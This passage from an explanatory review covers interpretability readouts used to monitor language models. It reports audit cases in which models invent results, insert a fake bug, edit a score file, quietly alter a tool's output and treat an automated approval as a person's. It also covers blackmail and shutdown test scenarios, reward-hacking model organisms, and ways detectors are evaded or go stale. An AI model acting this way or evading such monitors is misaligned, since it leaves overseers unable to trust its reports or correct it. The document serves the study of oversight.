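| Probe with 10-token windows | 0.7% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

A developer who tested the first probe only on short prompts would not have learned that it misses nearly every long attack. Training on long texts also helps, but in these experiments it cost 22 times as much.

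The window probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge each prompt. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe's verdict when its score was clearly low or clearly high and the language model's verdict otherwise. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty is large enough that Flash alone could be the more accurate of the two.

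None of these detectors is reliable against someone who tries to evade it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as innocent-looking stories, the window probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

### The blackmail test

Detecting a model's own intentions is harder than detecting harmful requests because there are few confirmed examples to train on. Anthropic has used the Jacobian lens for this in audits, where researchers put a model in a difficult situation and study what it does.

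In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. As the model read about the affair, the lens showed "leverage", "compromise" and "scandal". As it read about the shutdown, the lens showed "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the reply, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but also "solution".

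Yet the unmodified model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, 30 for each of six versions of the scenario. An alarm triggered by "leverage" would have been correct if the aim was to detect whether the model noticed the opportunity, but false if the aim was to catch blackmail. The developer has to choose between these aims before measuring error rates.

The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. To test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the lens vectors of 28 tokens, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", at every position in the readable band. The model then wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so suspicion of a test wasn't the only reason for its good behaviour.

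Nanda had this experiment in mind when he questioned edits that may change a model's behavior by changing what it writes. If the model hasn't written that it's in a test, it may behave as if it isn't in one. He still expects a real effect, because in the normal runs the model never attempted blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test.

The numbers support him to some extent. About 52 of the normal runs didn't mention a test. If silence alone led to blackmail at the rate seen after the ablation, about 7%, the chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 runs would be about 2%. But this estimate is rough, because the silent runs aren't a random sample and runs of the same scenario resemble each other. A cleaner test would forbid the same words in the output while leaving the activations unchanged.

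### A prompt injection and four other audits

In another audit, Claude Opus 4.5 could search for anything it was curious about and chose recent interpretability research. The auditing agent returned invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus 4.5 ignored these results and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead.

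Inside the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which suggests that the model took them for a prompt injection. From the transcript alone, one might instead suspect that it was protecting its developer. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, the lens showed "honest", "truth" and "disclosure". Nanda was very impressed because he wouldn't have thought of the prompt-injection explanation. The readout doesn't prove that this belief caused the omission, which would take an ablation, and it doesn't excuse the invented progress.

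Gurnee and colleagues also describe four cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release:

- The model failed to find a bug in an operating-system kernel and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as it changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.
- Asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" and "realistic".
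- The model replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without saying so. The lens showed "secret" just after the wrong output appeared.
- The model had a helper program approve an action, then treated the approval as if a person had given it. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud".

In the third case, the lens showed "hiding" at the tool call, before the wrong output arrived. The researchers attribute this to the instructions, which described tool calls as private. The prompt's wording would have caused any alarm at that point, even though the model later concealed something.

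The word "fake" refers to different things in these audits: the scenario in the blackmail test, the search results in the prompt injection, and the model's own work in the kernel case. Only the last would justify an alarm about deception by the model, and the lens doesn't show which one is meant. A person or a language model has to read the passage to find out. Nanda suggests giving a language model the top ten lens tokens from every position and asking what stands out.

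All these cases show what the lens can reveal after an auditor has found something odd. They don't provide a false-alarm rate, because that requires counting how often "panic" or "fake" appears in ordinary sessions.

### Two models with hidden aims

Model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known hidden behaviour, allow a fairer test. The first, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, exploits flaws in coding tests to get a high score without doing the task (reward hacking). They trained it on documents that describe such tricks, then on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. Later safety training made it behave well in conversations but not in longer coding tasks.

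Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to this model at each of the three stages and to a clean model. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "secretly" and "hidden" were among the lens's top ten at the start of the reply. One request was for a function that checks credit-card numbers, with no test to cheat on. The lens showed "code", "request" and "prompt" in the clean model, and "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at all three stages of the other model. Over all 40 requests, the counted words were common at every stage and almost absent in the clean model.

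The signal was clearest when the researchers made the reply begin with "I" and read the lens at that token. It was weaker when they averaged over the first 20 tokens that the model wrote itself. A monitor on live traffic can't make the reply begin with "I", so it would need a second run to use the first method.

The words were already common when the model had trained only on the documents and had not yet practised cheating, so they may reflect the subject of the documents as much as an intention to deceive. Nanda suspects that this kind of misbehaviour is easy to detect anyway. The clean model's near-zero count is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since even zero alarms on 40 requests would be compatible with a rate of about 7%.

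The second model's hidden aim, like that of the Claude Haiku 3.5 version in the test with the fictitious Oxford study, is to exploit the supposed biases of reward models. The researchers gave it neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that touch on one of the biases, such as a recipe for banana bread, and questions about itself. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens for all three kinds of prompt, most often when a bias was relevant. Neither word appeared in a model without the hidden aim. The logit lens found neither word in the misaligned model, so an auditor using only that lens would have missed this sign of the hidden aim.

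Nanda found this result very impressive, because teams of researchers had needed a lot of effort to find the same aim. But he warns that training a model organism may make it think about one narrow subject all the time. A model that developed a hidden aim on its own might show it much less often. The auditor also has to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list that includes ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat". Comparing the list with one from an earlier version of the model makes the revealing words stand out, but outsiders often don't have an earlier version.

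### Comparing the lens with a word count

A readout is only worth running if it reveals more than the transcript does. A simple baseline is a classifier that uses only the words in the transcript, giving more weight to words that are frequent in that transcript and rare in others. If the classifier does as well as the readout, access to the activations has added nothing.

A commenter on Nanda's review reports such a comparison for Qwen2.5-7B. The model sometimes followed a hint in the prompt without saying so, and the monitor had to identify those cases. On new examples, the Jacobian lens scored 0.746 and the word-based baseline scored 0.690, on what appears to be a scale where 0.5 is chance. The lens's lead was smaller than the minimum the commenter had set in advance.

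The commenter also ran a control on the same questions without hints, keeping the labels from the versions with hints. With no hint to follow, a good monitor should score 0.5. The lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The whole interval lies above 0.5, although the commenter calls the result chance. The lens may have partly detected the kind of question on which the model tends to follow hints, such as difficult ones, instead of the hidden behaviour itself.

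This is weak evidence, since it comes from an online comment about one small model and one behaviour. But it's the right kind of test, and it should be run on larger models too. It should include a control without the hidden behaviour, as this one did, and use a language model that reads the transcript as a baseline, which is harder to beat than a word count.

### Internal readouts in system cards

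A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's recent cards use internal readouts mainly to investigate behaviour that other tests found. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic monitored feature activity to follow up cases of deception by omission, including the one with the invented search results. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse-autoencoder features and other methods as practical tools for investigating behaviour.

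The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes something closer to a monitor. According to hugobowne's summary in *White-Box Interpretability*, a program flagged training transcripts in which features reached the 99th percentile of their activity. The flagged transcripts included episodes of strategic manipulation and attempts to get round security. In one, a feature labelled as guilt and shame was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. A percentile threshold always flags something, even if the model behaves perfectly, so the number of alarms is a poor measure of how often a model misbehaves. The threshold is still a reasonable way to choose which transcripts to read first.

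In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internal states indicate awareness that these actions break the rules. If the transcript doesn't mention that awareness, a reader might mistake such an action for an honest error.

Readouts also help to interpret what models say about being tested. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5, but according to its system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic found that the later Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of tests significantly more than earlier models did. Neither finding measures what the model represents internally. Nanda says that if a lens showed such awareness in a test the model hadn't mentioned, he would become moderately more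 confident that the model suspected a test.

If an activation monitor works on the tasks in question, it could also complement the monitoring of written reasoning when a model such as GPT-6 Astra writes little or none.

### What a monitor can miss

A model may misbehave without any sign in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might run outside the J-space, as other automatic computation does. A probe could still detect such behaviour because it reads the whole activation, but it needs labelled examples, and none exist for a hidden aim that nobody has seen before.

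A monitor can also miss concepts that have no one-token name. For example, a word list that contains "blackmail" never matches if the lens can show only "black". Nanda suspects reward hacking has a similar problem, because "reward" alone can mean many things.

Retraining can also make a monitor out of date. In the model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, safety training reduced the number of deception words in the lens, but the model continued to misbehave on longer coding tasks. A threshold set before that training could have missed the misbehaviour afterwards. Even training on text alone can change a readout. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when a user interrupted its work and asked for them. Afterwards, "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens during similar work without any interruption. The model's behaviour also improved,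 so the readout had tracked a real change, but scores from before and after the training were not comparable.

After each round of training, the developer should run the monitor again on ordinary traffic and on a fixed set of known bad transcripts, and reset the threshold if either result has changed. The developer should also keep the alarms out of training, because a model trained against a monitor can learn to avoid setting it off without giving up the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.
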